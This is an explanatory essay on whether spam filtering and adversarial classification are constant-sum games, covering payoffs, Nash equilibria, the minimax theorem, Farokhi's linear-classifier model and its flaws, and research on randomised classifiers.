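# Constant-sum games in spam filtering and classification: does the attacker's gain equal the classifier's loss?

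## Spam filtering as a game between two players

A spam filter is a program that decides whether to deliver each incoming email or label it as spam, which is unwanted email sent in bulk. The security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam, including scams, malicious software and phishing (messages that pose as a bank or a supplier to steal passwords or money). Computer scientists treat filtering as a classification problem, in which a program sorts items into classes, here "spam" and "legitimate". Unlike most of the data that such programs sort, spam is written by people who find out what gets delivered and rewrite their messages accordingly. Some research on filtering therefore uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides. Many game-theoretic models of filtering assume that the filter and the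 spammer divide a fixed total, so that whatever one gains the other loses.

### The four outcomes of filtering

A hypothetical mail server receives 1,000 messages in a day, 450 of them spam, which is close to the share Kaspersky reports. Each message is either spam or legitimate, and the filter can classify it correctly or incorrectly, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Spam (450 messages) | Legitimate (550 messages) |
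|---|---|---|
| Filter labels it spam | 405 (true positives) | 11 (false positives) |
| Filter delivers it | 45 (false negatives) | 539 (true negatives) |

The names in brackets are standard in statistics. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for programmers, arranges a spam filter's outcomes in the same way.

Three rates follow from the counts. The catch rate is the share of spam that the filter labels spam (405 out of 450, or 0.9). The evasion rate is the share of spam that the filter delivers (45 out of 450, or 0.1). The filter either catches or delivers each spam message, so the evasion rate is always one minus the catch rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate mail that the filter labels spam (11 out of 550, or 0.02). It cannot be calculated from the catch rate because it is measured on different messages.

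Accuracy, the share of all messages that the filter labels correctly, is 94.4% on this imagined day. It treats both kinds of error alike, and Google advises against relying on it when one kind is more harmful than the other. A filter that delivered every message would catch no spam but still be 55% accurate here.

Spam filters usually label messages based on a score. In Google's example, a model estimates the probability that a message is spam, and the designer picks a threshold above which the filter labels it spam. Messages scoring 0.51 and 0.99 both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the second does at 0.95. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, which can increase both the spam it catches and its false alarms but can't reduce either.

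Good commercial filters do much better than the imagined one. In Virus Bulletin's independent test of March 2026, one product caught 99.979% of the spam and another caught 92.759% (*VBSpam email security comparative review*, 2026). At 450 spam messages a day, the first would let through about one message every eleven days and the second about 33 every day. In the September round, the better of these two products caught 99.994%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.00% (Răileanu and Luca, 2026, *VBSpam email security comparative review*). These figures hold for the spam that reached the testers, but a catch rate depends as much on the stream of spam, which spammers control, as on the filter.

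### Where the game view came from

Spammers had learned to defeat early filters by adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues therefore proposed treating filtering as "a game between the classifier and the adversary", with costs on both sides. In one of their tests, a standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages as originally written, and all 481 once a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio call the paper seminal in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016).

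The disguises have changed since 2004. Răileanu and Luca describe a Romanian phishing message from August 2026 that imitated a bank's request to renew a legal consent. Its link was a numerical address in an unusual notation, which simple link-checking tools can fail to recognise. Kaspersky reports phishing links inside QR codes, which recipients scan with a phone that may have weaker protection than their office computer.

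### Players, payoffs and best responses

A mathematical game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. In their textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) call this the normal form of a game. The payoff is a number that each player tries to maximize. "The filter", as a player, means the people who design and tune it.

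Suppose the filter can be strict or lenient and the spammer can send plain or disguised spam. The strict filter lets through plain spam with probability 0.1 and disguised spam with probability 0.5. For the lenient filter, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. These numbers are invented, though the first matches the imagined day above. Disguise helps the spammer against either filter, but it helps more against the strict one, which stops 90% of plain spam.

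Let the filter's payoff be the catch rate and the spammer's payoff the evasion rate. In each cell below the filter's payoff comes first.

| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Lenient filter | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.7 |

A player's best response is the move that gives the highest payoff against a given move by the other player. Against plain spam, the filter gets 0.9 by being strict and 0.4 by being lenient. Against disguised spam, it gets 0.5 and 0.3, so being strict is its best response in both cases. Against a strict filter, the spammer gets 0.5 with disguise and 0.1 without it. Against a lenient filter, the spammer gets 0.7 and 0.6, so disguise is the spammer's best response in both cases.

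A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The only equilibrium in this game is a strict filter against disguised spam, where 225 of the day's 450 spam messages get through. This is not the best outcome in the table for either player. The filter does best when it is strict and the spam is plain, and the spammer does best when the filter is lenient and the spam is disguised.

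In this example each player has one action that is best whatever the other does, so neither needs to predict the other's choice. In many games, the best action depends on that choice. Suppose a filter has time to examine either the links or the attachments of each message, and a spammer can hide the fraud in either. If the filter always examines links, the spammer will use attachments, and if the filter then switches to attachments, the spammer will go back to links, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. Game theorists call this matching pennies, after a game in which two people each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ.

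A mixed strategy, a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities, does work. Say the filter examines links with probability *p* and attachments otherwise. Fraud in a link then gets through with probability 1 − *p*, and fraud in an attachment with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.7 the spammer puts everything in attachments and succeeds 70% of the time. The two hiding places work equally well only at *p* = 0.5, and the same reasoning leads the spammer to use each of them half the time. These two mixed strategies form the equilibrium. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give John Nash's proof that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium once players may randomise. Dritsoula and colleagues found that in most interesting cases of their classification model no equilibrium in fixed choices exists, because an attacker facing a predictable classifier would avoid detection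 completely, and a classifier facing a predictable attacker would detect every attack.

The payoff from mixed strategies is an average, weighted by probability. If the filter in the table is strict for 80% of messages and lenient for 20%, and all the spam is disguised, the evasion rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54 and the catch rate is 0.46.

### Fixed totals, and why the units do not matter

The two payoffs in every cell of the table add up to 1, and so do 0.54 and 0.46. Shoham and Leyton-Brown define a two-player game as constant-sum if there is some number *c* such that

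*u*₁(*a*) + *u*₂(*a*) = *c* for every combination of actions *a*,

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the players' payoffs. If *c* is zero, the game is zero-sum. Games of this kind have properties that others lack, the minimax theorem first among them.

The restriction to two players matters. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that anyone can make any game zero-sum by adding a dummy player who affects nothing and whose payoff brings the total to zero. We therefore learn very little from calling a three-player game zero-sum. The spam game has two players because legitimate senders have no strategy (they write the mail they would have written anyway) and recipients' interests enter only through the filter's payoff.

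Subtracting 1 from the filter's payoff in every cell changes each cell's total from 1 to 0. The filter's payoff is then minus the evasion rate (−0.1, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.7) instead of the catch rate. Strict still beats lenient by 0.5 against plain spam and by 0.2 against disguised spam, so the filter's best choice stays the same.

Rescaling one player's payoffs also leaves both players' choices unchanged, although it makes the fixed total harder to see. If we multiply the spammer's payoffs by 5, perhaps to express them in money, and leave the filter's as catch rates, the spammer gets 0.5 or 2.5 against a strict filter and 3.0 or 3.5 against a lenient one. The two players' payoffs now add up to 1.4, 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 in the four cells, so the total no longer looks constant. But disguise is still the spammer's best response to either filter, and strict against disguised is still the equilibrium.

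Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, states the general rule. Replace a player's payoff *u* by

*u*′ = α*u* + *k*,

where α is any positive number and *k* is a constant that may differ from one action of the *opponent* to the next. No best response changes, and therefore no equilibrium does either. The reason is short. To find a best response, a player compares actions while holding the opponent's action still; *k* is then the same on both sides of the comparison and drops out, and multiplying both sides by a positive number cannot reverse it. Tewolde's illustration is a player who receives an extra 10 dollars whenever the opponent plays a third strategy. The money is welcome but gives that player no reason to act differently. Ten dollars for choosing a particular action of one's own would be another matter. Tewolde also proves a converse: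 among transformations that convert each payoff separately, no other kind leaves the best responses alone in every game.

Plotting the payoffs helps to separate two versions of the rule. On a graph with the filter's payoff on the horizontal axis and the spammer's on the vertical axis, the four cells of the table lie on a straight line that slopes downwards. Multiplying the spammer's payoffs by 5 makes the line steeper but keeps it straight. The essay *zero sum is a misnomer* proposes a better definition of what people mean by "zero sum", which is that the outcomes fall on a line of negative slope, whatever the units.

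That definition is narrower than Tewolde's rule. Suppose the filter receives a bonus of 0.2 whenever the spam is disguised. Its payoffs against disguised spam rise to 0.7 and 0.5, the two players' payoffs now total 1 in one column and 1.2 in the other, and the four points no longer lie on any line. The bonus depends only on what the spammer does, so it changes neither player's best responses. The game is no longer constant-sum, but it is strategically equivalent to zero-sum, meaning that it has the same best responses as some zero-sum game.

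So adding up the payoffs in a table is a poor test of whether two players are opposed. In *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) prove a general form of an observation they trace to 1957, that an adversarial game is a zero-sum game in different units. Adversarial roughly means that whatever one player prefers, the other disprefers. For spam, we therefore need to check the preferences behind the payoffs.

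In the strict-or-lenient example, the players' preferences are opposed by construction, since one cares only about the catch rate and the other only about the evasion rate. People who run real filters also lose something when a legitimate message disappears, and real spammers have expenses and make their money from sales rather than deliveries. Dritsoula and colleagues consider the zero-sum assumption overly pessimistic in practice and build a game without it, but find that their game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. This leaves open whether the fixed total is a fact about spam, a convenient model, or a mistake.

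## The argument that catches and evasions add up to a fixed total

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification*, Farokhi (2019) builds a game on the fact that the catch rate and the evasion rate always add up to 1, and uses spam filtering as the main example.

### The proof

Farokhi makes the catch rate the filter's payoff and the evasion rate the spammer's. In symbols,

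P(filter labels it spam | spam) + P(filter delivers it | spam) = 1,

where the vertical bar means "given that the message is". Farokhi's Proposition 1 states that the game is therefore constant-sum, and the line above is the whole proof. It holds for every filter and every way of editing spam. If the spammer on the imagined day finds a disguise that gets 150 of the 450 spam messages through instead of 45, the two rates become 0.667 and 0.333, and the total is still 1.

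The proof assumes exactly two outcomes and a definite class for every message. A message that the filter delivers with a warning has to count as either caught or delivered. A newsletter that the recipient signed up for and forgot has to count as either spam or legitimate, and both players have to count it the same way.

With that settled, the addition is indisputable. The claim that these two probabilities measure what the players want still needs defending, and it has several parts.

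### What the payoffs leave out

Both players' payoffs depend only on the probability that a spam message evades the filter. The spammer's payoff excludes sales, the risk of prosecution and even the number of messages sent. A spammer who goes from sending 450 messages at an evasion rate of 0.1 to 4,500 at 0.05 reaches 225 inboxes instead of 45, but the spammer's payoff halves. The filter's payoff excludes computing costs, complaints and what happens to legitimate mail.

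The total of the two players' payoffs stays fixed only if both also give messages the same weights. The catch rate counts each spam message once, so a fake bank email matters as much as a pill advertisement to both the filter and the spammer. If recipients lose more from the bank email while the spammer earns the same from both, catching one instead of the other changes the total.

Without limits on their moves, players with such narrow interests would behave absurdly. The spammer would replace each advertisement with an innocent note, which would get through but sell nothing, and the filter would label every message spam. Farokhi prevents both by restricting the players' moves without changing their payoffs. The squared size of the spammer's change to a message, averaged over all spam, may not exceed ε, and the filter's false-alarm rate may not exceed δ, which is below one half.

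A limit works differently from a penalty for each false alarm or edit. Suppose the false-alarm rate on the imagined day is capped at 0.02, so the filter may mislabel at most 11 of the 550 legitimate messages. The filter would not let one more spam message through to eliminate those 11 false alarms, and it would not accept a twelfth false alarm to catch all 45 spam messages it now misses. The spammer likewise would use the whole edit budget for the slightest gain in the evasion rate but would not exceed it for any gain.

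These two limits therefore exclude a designer who weighs lost mail against caught spam, and a spammer who stops editing early because disguise costs money or weakens the sales pitch. Including these effects would mean counting them in a player's payoff, and the payoffs would then no longer add up to 1.

### Gaussian messages and a linear filter

The proof does not depend on what the messages look like or how the filter works. Farokhi adds those details to calculate what each player should do.

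In the model, a message is a list of numbers, which for email might be counts of particular words. Within each class, the numbers follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several numbers. The filter multiplies each number by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant, and labels the message spam if this score is above zero. Farokhi calls the filter a linear support vector machine, after a standard method for learning such weights, but chooses the weights by maximising the catch rate under the false-alarm ceiling.

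The spammer turns a message *x* into *y* = *Ax* + *w*. The matrix *A* stretches, shrinks or mixes the numbers in the message, and *w* adds a shift and random noise. Legitimate mail arrives unaltered because the spammer has no access to it. Farokhi restricts the spammer to edits of this form partly to match the filter, which is also linear, and partly to keep the mathematics simple. A spammer who could make any edit could do at least as much damage.

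The assumptions fit together because a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers is itself Gaussian, and remains so after an edit of this kind. The catch rate then depends on only two quantities, the average score *m* of the edited spam and the standard deviation σ of those scores:

catch rate = Φ(*m*/σ).

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. The filter chooses weights that maximize *m*/σ, and the spammer chooses edits that minimize it. Shifting messages towards the filter's threshold lowers *m*. Adding noise also helps the spammer as long as the average spam message still scores above zero, because more messages then cross the threshold.

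One of Farokhi's examples uses invented data with two numbers per message. Both average 0 in legitimate mail and 3 in spam, and the filter may flag at most 1% of legitimate mail. The best filter catches 99.93% of unedited spam. With an edit budget of 2, the spammer can move every message a distance of √2 straight towards the threshold, which raises the evasion rate from 0.07% to about 13% if the filter doesn't change. Farokhi puts the increase at 493%, which must be a mistake or refer to something else, since an increase of that size would bring the evasion rate to only 0.4%.

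### The heart-disease test

Farokhi's test on real data uses medical records rather than email. The records come from a public collection covering 70,000 people, with eleven entries for each person, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol level. People with heart disease take the place of spam, and the attacker forges medical documents, with as few changes as possible, to pass a test for life insurance. Farokhi rescaled the entries to a similar size and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each group. The ceiling on false alarms was 10% and the edit budget was 1.

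| | True negative rate (healthy people classified as healthy) | Evasion rate (people with heart disease classified as healthy) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.8986 | 0.2000 | 0.8000 |
| Attacker, unprepared classifier | 0.8986 | 0.9758 | 0.0242 |
| Computed equilibrium | 0.9130 | 0.6303 | 0.3697 |

The unprepared classifier keeps the weights that were best when nobody forged anything, and nearly everyone with heart disease gets past it. The attacker's result improves from 0.2000 to 0.9758, an increase of 388%. Farokhi calls this a 488% improvement, but 488% is the second number as a percentage of the first.

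A classifier that takes the forger into account lowers the evasion rate by 0.3455, to 0.6303. This reverses a little less than half of the 0.7758 increase that forgery caused, and most people with heart disease still evade detection. Farokhi notes that lowering the rate further would require raising the limit on false alarms.

These rates probably come from far fewer than 70,000 people. To four decimal places, the three evasion rates equal 33, 161 and 104 out of 165, and the two true negative rates equal 124 and 126 out of 138. If Farokhi had tested the classifier on thousands of people, the rates would be unlikely to all match fractions with such small denominators. If these denominators are right, the rise in the true negative rate from 0.8986 to 0.9130 is a difference of two people.

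The catch rate and the evasion rate add up to 1 in every row, as they would for any classifier and any attacker. The test therefore measures how much damage forgery can do in this model, but it is not evidence that real attackers and classifiers have the model's payoffs.

### Why accuracy does not have a fixed total

The proof does not apply to accuracy, which depends on legitimate mail as well as spam. If *s* is the share of spam in all mail, then

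accuracy = *s* × (1 − evasion rate) + (1 − *s*) × true negative rate.

The true negative rate is the share of legitimate mail that the filter delivers, or one minus the false-alarm rate. Rearranging gives

accuracy + *s* × evasion rate = *s* + (1 − *s*) × true negative rate.

The left-hand side is the filter's accuracy plus uncaught spam as a share of all mail. The right-hand side is constant only if the false-alarm rate is constant.

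Suppose the designer lowers the threshold on the imagined day. The filter now catches 415 spam messages instead of 405, but it mislabels 30 legitimate messages instead of 11. Accuracy falls from 94.4% to 93.5%. The spam that gets through also falls from 4.5% of all mail to 3.5%. A designer who cares about accuracy and a spammer who cares about deliveries are both worse off, which cannot happen in a constant-sum game.

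The total also changes slightly in the heart-disease figures. If half of the people have heart disease (*s* = 0.5), the total is 0.9493 both without an attacker and when an attacker faces the unprepared classifier. It stays the same because the classifier is the same and the attacker doesn't change healthy people's records. The total rises to 0.9565 at the computed equilibrium because the new classifier raises fewer false alarms.

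In theory, all three totals should have been 0.95. A classifier that maximizes only its catch rate will raise its false alarm rate to the allowed limit, since lowering the threshold always catches more, and its true negative rate will be exactly 0.9. The small departures may arise because medical records do not quite follow bell curves, or because the test included so few people. The total for accuracy is fixed only while the classifier's false alarm rate is exactly at that limit, whereas the total in Farokhi's proof is fixed for every classifier.

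### Whether one player's move restricts the other's

Farokhi's definition of the game is more general than this model requires. It allows each player's available moves to depend on what the other player does, as in what the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu called a competitive economy.

Such a dependence would be a problem, because the standard theorems about zero-sum games assume that each player's set of moves is fixed. *Distributed convergence to Nash equilibria in two-network zero-sum games* (Gharesifard and Cortés, 2012), for example, states the minimax theorem this way. If a spammer could make legitimate mail look more like spam, the filter would have to become more lenient to stay under its false-alarm ceiling. The spammer would then gain by taking options away from the filter, even though the catch rate and the evasion rate still added up to 1.

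In Farokhi's model neither player can do this. The false-alarm ceiling applies to legitimate mail, which the spammer never alters, so only the filter determines whether the ceiling is met. The edit budget limits how much the edited spam can differ from the original, and the filter can't affect that difference. Each player's set of allowed moves is therefore fixed, and the game is constant-sum in the ordinary sense.

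### Whether the calculation reaches an equilibrium

Farokhi looks for the equilibrium iteratively, starting with some filter and some way of editing spam. Each step finds each player's best response to the other's current move, then shifts both players part of the way towards those responses. The fraction is ϖ/n at step n, where ϖ is a number between 0 and 1. Farokhi states that this converges to an equilibrium because the game is constant-sum, and cites Barron, Goebel and Jensen (2010), *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Games*, for the theorem.

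Such a theorem needs other conditions besides a constant sum, and they are easy to see in an earlier version that Hofbauer and Sorin (2006) proved in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games*. In filtering terms, they compare the highest catch rate that any filter could achieve against the current edits with the lowest catch rate to which any edits could reduce the current filter. The gap between these two rates is zero only at an equilibrium. If both players move continuously towards their best responses, the gap after time *t* is at most *e*^(−*t*) times its starting value. The result carries over to separate steps, provided that the steps shrink towards zero but add up to infinity, as Farokhi's do.

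The payoff must also meet certain conditions. Hofbauer and Sorin require it to be continuous, concave in the strategy of the player who wants it high, and convex in the strategy of the player who wants it low. For the filter, concavity means that averaging two filters weight by weight gives a filter that catches at least the average of what the two catch. According to Gharesifard and Cortés, the theorem of Barron and colleagues needs only quasiconcavity for one player and quasiconvexity for the other, which are weaker properties. For the filter, quasiconcavity means that the averaged filter catches at least as much as the worse of the two.

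Farokhi's payoff does not have even this weaker property. For example, a message might be described by a single number that has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in legitimate mail, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 in spam. One filter labels a message spam if the number is above 2.5, and a second if it is below −2.5. Both have a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, but the first catches 23% of the spam and the second 4%. The first has a weight of 0.4, the second has a weight of −0.4, and both have a constant of −1. The averaged filter has a weight of 0, so it gives every message a score of −1 and catches nothing.

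The payoff is not continuous either. Halving all of a filter's weights and its constant changes none of its labels, so we can shrink these numbers towards zero without changing the filter's catch rate. Filters with very different catch rates can therefore have nearly identical weights and constants.

Averaging can do this kind of harm only when at least one of the two filters catches less than half of the spam. The computed equilibrium is in that range, with a catch rate of 0.3697. Another step in the calculation can also fail there. To find the filter's best response with standard optimisation software, Farokhi requires a certain quantity to be at most 1 instead of exactly 1. This is harmless if the filter can catch at least half of the spam. If it can't, setting every weight to zero gives a higher value in the rewritten problem than any working filter does, and the software no longer returns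 a best response. The catch rate of 0.3697 comes from the records, not the fitted bell curves, so it does not prove that the calculation went wrong, but Farokhi has not proved that 0.6303 is the evasion rate at an equilibrium.

Farokhi looks for an equilibrium in which each player settles on a single policy, but such an equilibrium may not exist. The model of Dritsoula and colleagues usually lacks one, and the minimax theorem in Gharesifard and Cortés guarantees one only for continuous payoffs with the same averaging property.

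Choosing at random between filters avoids the averaging problem. If the designer in the example tosses a coin for each message to choose between the two filters, the pair catches about 13% of the spam, halfway between their separate catch rates, whereas the averaged filter caught none. When both players choose at random from finite lists of filters and edits, every payoff is an average of this kind, and the theorem's conditions hold. Hofbauer and Sorin credit Julia Robinson with proving that a similar stepwise procedure, called fictitious play, converges to optimal strategies in such zero-sum games. Farokhi's Proposition 1 still holds because it is true for every outcome of the random choice.

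## What follows when the total is fixed

When the filter's and the spammer's payoffs add up to a constant, a designer can work out the filter's best strategy without predicting what spammers will do. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games where two players choose at random from finite lists of moves.

### A filter with time for one check

The earlier filter, which has time to check either the links or the attachments of each message but not both, illustrates this. Suppose now that the right check sometimes fails, and that the rest of the filter catches some fraud even when the wrong part is checked. The table gives the evasion rates.

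| | Fraud in a link | Fraud in an attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Filter checks links | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Filter checks attachments | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the filter always checks links, spammers will use attachments and get 70% of their messages through, or 315 of the 450 on the imagined day. Always checking attachments is no better.

Now let the filter check links with probability *q* and attachments otherwise. The evasion rate is

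0.1*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*) = 0.7 − 0.6*q* for fraud in links, and

0.7*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.6*q* for fraud in attachments.

A spammer who knows *q* uses links or attachments, whichever has the higher success rate. As *q* rises, one rate falls and the other rises, so the higher of the two is lowest where they are equal, at *q* = 0.5. Both rates are then 0.4, and 180 messages get through instead of 315. Even if the designer published these odds, spammers would still get 40% of their messages through, whatever mixture of links and attachments they used.

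A spammer can guarantee the same 0.4 by using each hiding place half the time, so neither player can count on doing better against a competent opponent.

The best odds can be uneven. If the link check is less reliable and misses 30% of the fraud in links, the two rates become 0.7 − 0.4*q* and 0.1 + 0.6*q*. They meet at *q* = 0.6, where 46% of the fraud gets through. The filter should run its worse check more often, because otherwise fraud in links would be more likely to get through than fraud elsewhere.

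Public odds are harmless only if the individual draws stay secret. If a filter tossed one coin each morning and ran the same check all day, a spammer could send a few test messages, learn which check was running, and get 70% of the rest through. Making a fresh draw for every message prevents this.

### The minimax theorem and its consequences

Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the catch rate when the filter uses mixed strategy *x* and the spammer uses mixed strategy *y*. The theorem states that

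max over *x* of [min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)].

On the left, the filter picks its probabilities first and the spammer replies knowing them. On the right, the spammer goes first. Moving second can't hurt, so the left side is never larger than the right in any game, and by the theorem the two are equal. Game theorists call this shared number the value of the game, and a filter strategy that guarantees it is a minimax strategy. In the example, the value is a catch rate of 0.6. If both players had to make fixed choices, the left side would be 0.3 and the right side 0.9.

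The equation contains only the filter's payoff. The fixed total connects it to the spammer's behaviour, because a spammer whose payoff is 1 − *u* gains most from the reply that hurts the filter most. Suppose that *x*₀ and *y*₀ form an equilibrium. Since *y*₀ is the spammer's best response to *x*₀, any other reply leaves the filter with at least as much:

*u*(*x*₀, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*₀, *y*₀) for every *y*.

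The filter's equilibrium strategy guarantees the equilibrium catch rate, whatever the spammer does. Dritsoula and colleagues derive the same guarantee for their classification game from its strategic equivalence to a zero-sum game. The guarantee depends on the designer having a full list of the spammer's possible moves and the right catch rate for each. It no longer holds if, for example, spammers put the fraud in a QR code that neither check can read.

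A game can have several equilibria, but with a constant sum it doesn't matter which one the designer picks. Let *x*₁ and *y*₁ form another equilibrium. Then

*u*(*x*₀, *y*₀) ≤ *u*(*x*₀, *y*₁) ≤ *u*(*x*₁, *y*₁).

The first inequality holds because *y*₀ is the most harmful reply to *x*₀, and the second because *x*₁ is the filter's best response to *y*₁. Exchanging the two equilibria gives *u*(*x*₁, *y*₁) ≤ *u*(*x*₁, *y*₀) ≤ *u*(*x*₀, *y*₀), so all four catch rates are equal. Every equilibrium therefore has the same value, and *x*₀ also forms an equilibrium with *y*₁, so the designer doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the spammer has in mind.

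Other games lack this property. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Each arrangement is an equilibrium, but the drivers crash if each follows a different one. Brückner and Scheffer (2009) warn in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* that when a learner and its adversary follow different equilibria, a player can end up worse off than if it had used a worst-case strategy.

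The designer also loses nothing by announcing *x*₀, since the guarantee holds even if the spammer knows it. Without a fixed total, an announcement can change the result. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) argues for letting a learner commit to a random choice among classifiers.

### Infinitely many filters

Von Neumann's theorem covers finite lists of moves, but a filter's weights can take any value, and a constant sum is then not enough to guarantee the theorem's result. If two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, any strategy, random or not, loses almost every time to a large enough reply. Limiting the range of moves does not always help. In one zero-sum game where both players choose numbers between 0 and 1, the first player can guarantee only 1/3, while the second cannot be sure of keeping the first below 3/7. The payoffs in that game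 can jump when a move changes slightly, as a filter's payoff does when a small edit takes a message across the threshold.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can shift every item, of either class, by up to a fixed distance. This attacker is stronger than a spammer, who cannot edit legitimate mail. With no other restriction, a trivial equilibrium in fixed choices can exist, in which the attacker pushes everything as far as possible towards the boundary between the classes and the classifier can do nothing to counter it. Pinot and colleagues then subtracted a small penalty from the attacker's payoff, either for each item moved or for the distance moved, and added it to the classifier's payoff so that the game stayed zero-sum. They proved that this game has no equilibrium in fixed choices.

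The proof compares the two players' best responses. With a penalty for each item moved, the attacker moves all the spam just above the threshold to below it and leaves any spam that is too far away to cross. The strip just above the threshold then contains no spam, so the classifier does better to label it legitimate. After that change, the attacker's old edits are no longer its best response.

Pinot and colleagues also proved that every deterministic classifier can be improved by randomly mixing it with a second one. The second is the best response to the strongest attack on the first. With suitable odds, the mixture does better against its own strongest attack than the first classifier does against the strongest attack on it. They assumed the attacker does not randomise and left open whether an equilibrium exists when both players do.

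*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for an attacker with a distance limit but no penalty, random play closes the gap between the lowest error rate that a classifier can guarantee and the highest that an attacker can force without seeing the classifier. For error rates, the theorem requires the classifier's score to vary continuously and a message exactly on the threshold to count as an error. The attacker always has an optimal strategy. The classifier can get arbitrarily close to its optimum, and can reach it exactly if it chooses from a finite list.

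Some infinite games have an equilibrium without randomness. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) gives a linear example in which the loss depends on how far each score is from its target, instead of counting errors. At equilibrium, the attacker cancels the average signal in the features it can distort enough, and the classifier gives those features no weight. Meunier and colleagues prove more generally that deterministic classifiers leave no gap if both the loss and the set of classifiers are convex. The error rate is not convex, which is also why averaging two working filters in Farokhi's model could produce a filter that caught nothing.

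### When choosing a filter at random helps

In an example from Meunier and colleagues, recast here as spam filtering, half of all messages are legitimate and sit at 0 on a line. The other half are spam, split equally between −1 and 1. One filter labels a message spam if it is below −0.5, and a second filter does so if it is above 0.5. Each filter misses half the spam, so it misclassifies a quarter of all messages.

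An attacker who can move any message by up to 1 can make either filter misclassify everything, by moving the spam to 0 and the legitimate mail into the region that the filter labels spam. Choosing between the filters by coin toss lowers the error rate to 3/4, because the attacker has to move each legitimate message left or right, and each direction fools only one filter.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly how much mixing helps. For each message, they take the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool, and subtract the highest probability with which any single edit fools the classifier drawn. They call the difference the matching penny gap and prove that

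error rate of the mixture = average error rate of its members − average gap.

In the example, the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for legitimate messages and zero for spam, since moving spam to 0 gets it past both filters. The average gap is 1/4, and 1 − 1/4 gives the 3/4 above.

The formula also shows when mixing doesn't help. If two filters apply different thresholds to the same score, any edit that gets spam past the stricter filter also gets it past the other. The gap is then zero, so randomising the threshold cannot beat the best fixed threshold on this measure.

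*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) proves that a designer choosing at random between two classifiers needs to consider only even odds or using one classifier alone. The 60–40 split between link and attachment checks is consistent with this result because the paper assumes an attacker who knows which edits will fool which classifier on each message, while the spammer in that example knows only the odds.

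Another theorem by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues weakens the case for randomising. When there are two classes, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. The deterministic classifier labels a message spam whenever the randomised classifier's probability of doing so exceeds a cutoff. The randomised classifier's error rate is at least the average error rate of these deterministic classifiers over all cutoffs, so some cutoff must do at least as well.

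In the example on the line, a cutoff below 1/2 gives a filter that labels both ends spam, and the attacker can make it wrong about every message. A cutoff of 1/2 or more gives a filter that delivers every message and is wrong about half of them. These error rates average 3/4, the same as the coin toss's error rate, so delivering everything beats the coin toss here.

This does not contradict Pinot and colleagues, whose attacker is penalized for edits, while the theorem's attacker faces only a distance limit. The theorem also requires that the designer can use the deterministic classifier it constructs. The filter with time for one check cannot, because it would have to run both checks on every message to compute the probability. Dbouk and Shanbhag point to the same saving in neural networks, where the best methods that combine every member's output need four to five times as much computing.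 A limit on false alarms may also rule out the deterministic classifier, because the theorem concerns a single error rate that includes both kinds of mistake, and the cutoff with the lowest error rate may exceed that limit.

With three or more classes, the best classifier may have to be random. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study that case.

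The practical evidence for mixtures is weaker than the theory suggests. Pinot and colleagues reported that their mixture of two image classifiers withstood attacks better than a single classifier trained against them. Dbouk and Shanbhag found the opposite with an attack designed for mixtures, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022).

All these results concern the average error per message, but a spammer may need only one copy of a fraud to arrive. If each copy gets through with probability 0.4 and the filter makes a new random draw each time, three copies give a 78% chance that at least one arrives. For classifiers that add random noise to their input, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes drawing several sets of noise in advance and taking a majority vote, so that identical copies always get the same label. The filter then has to run once for each vote.

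### Classifiers built for the worst case

Some researchers in the 2000s applied minimax reasoning directly to single, deterministic classifiers. They specified how the data could change, then looked for the classifier that performed best in the worst case.

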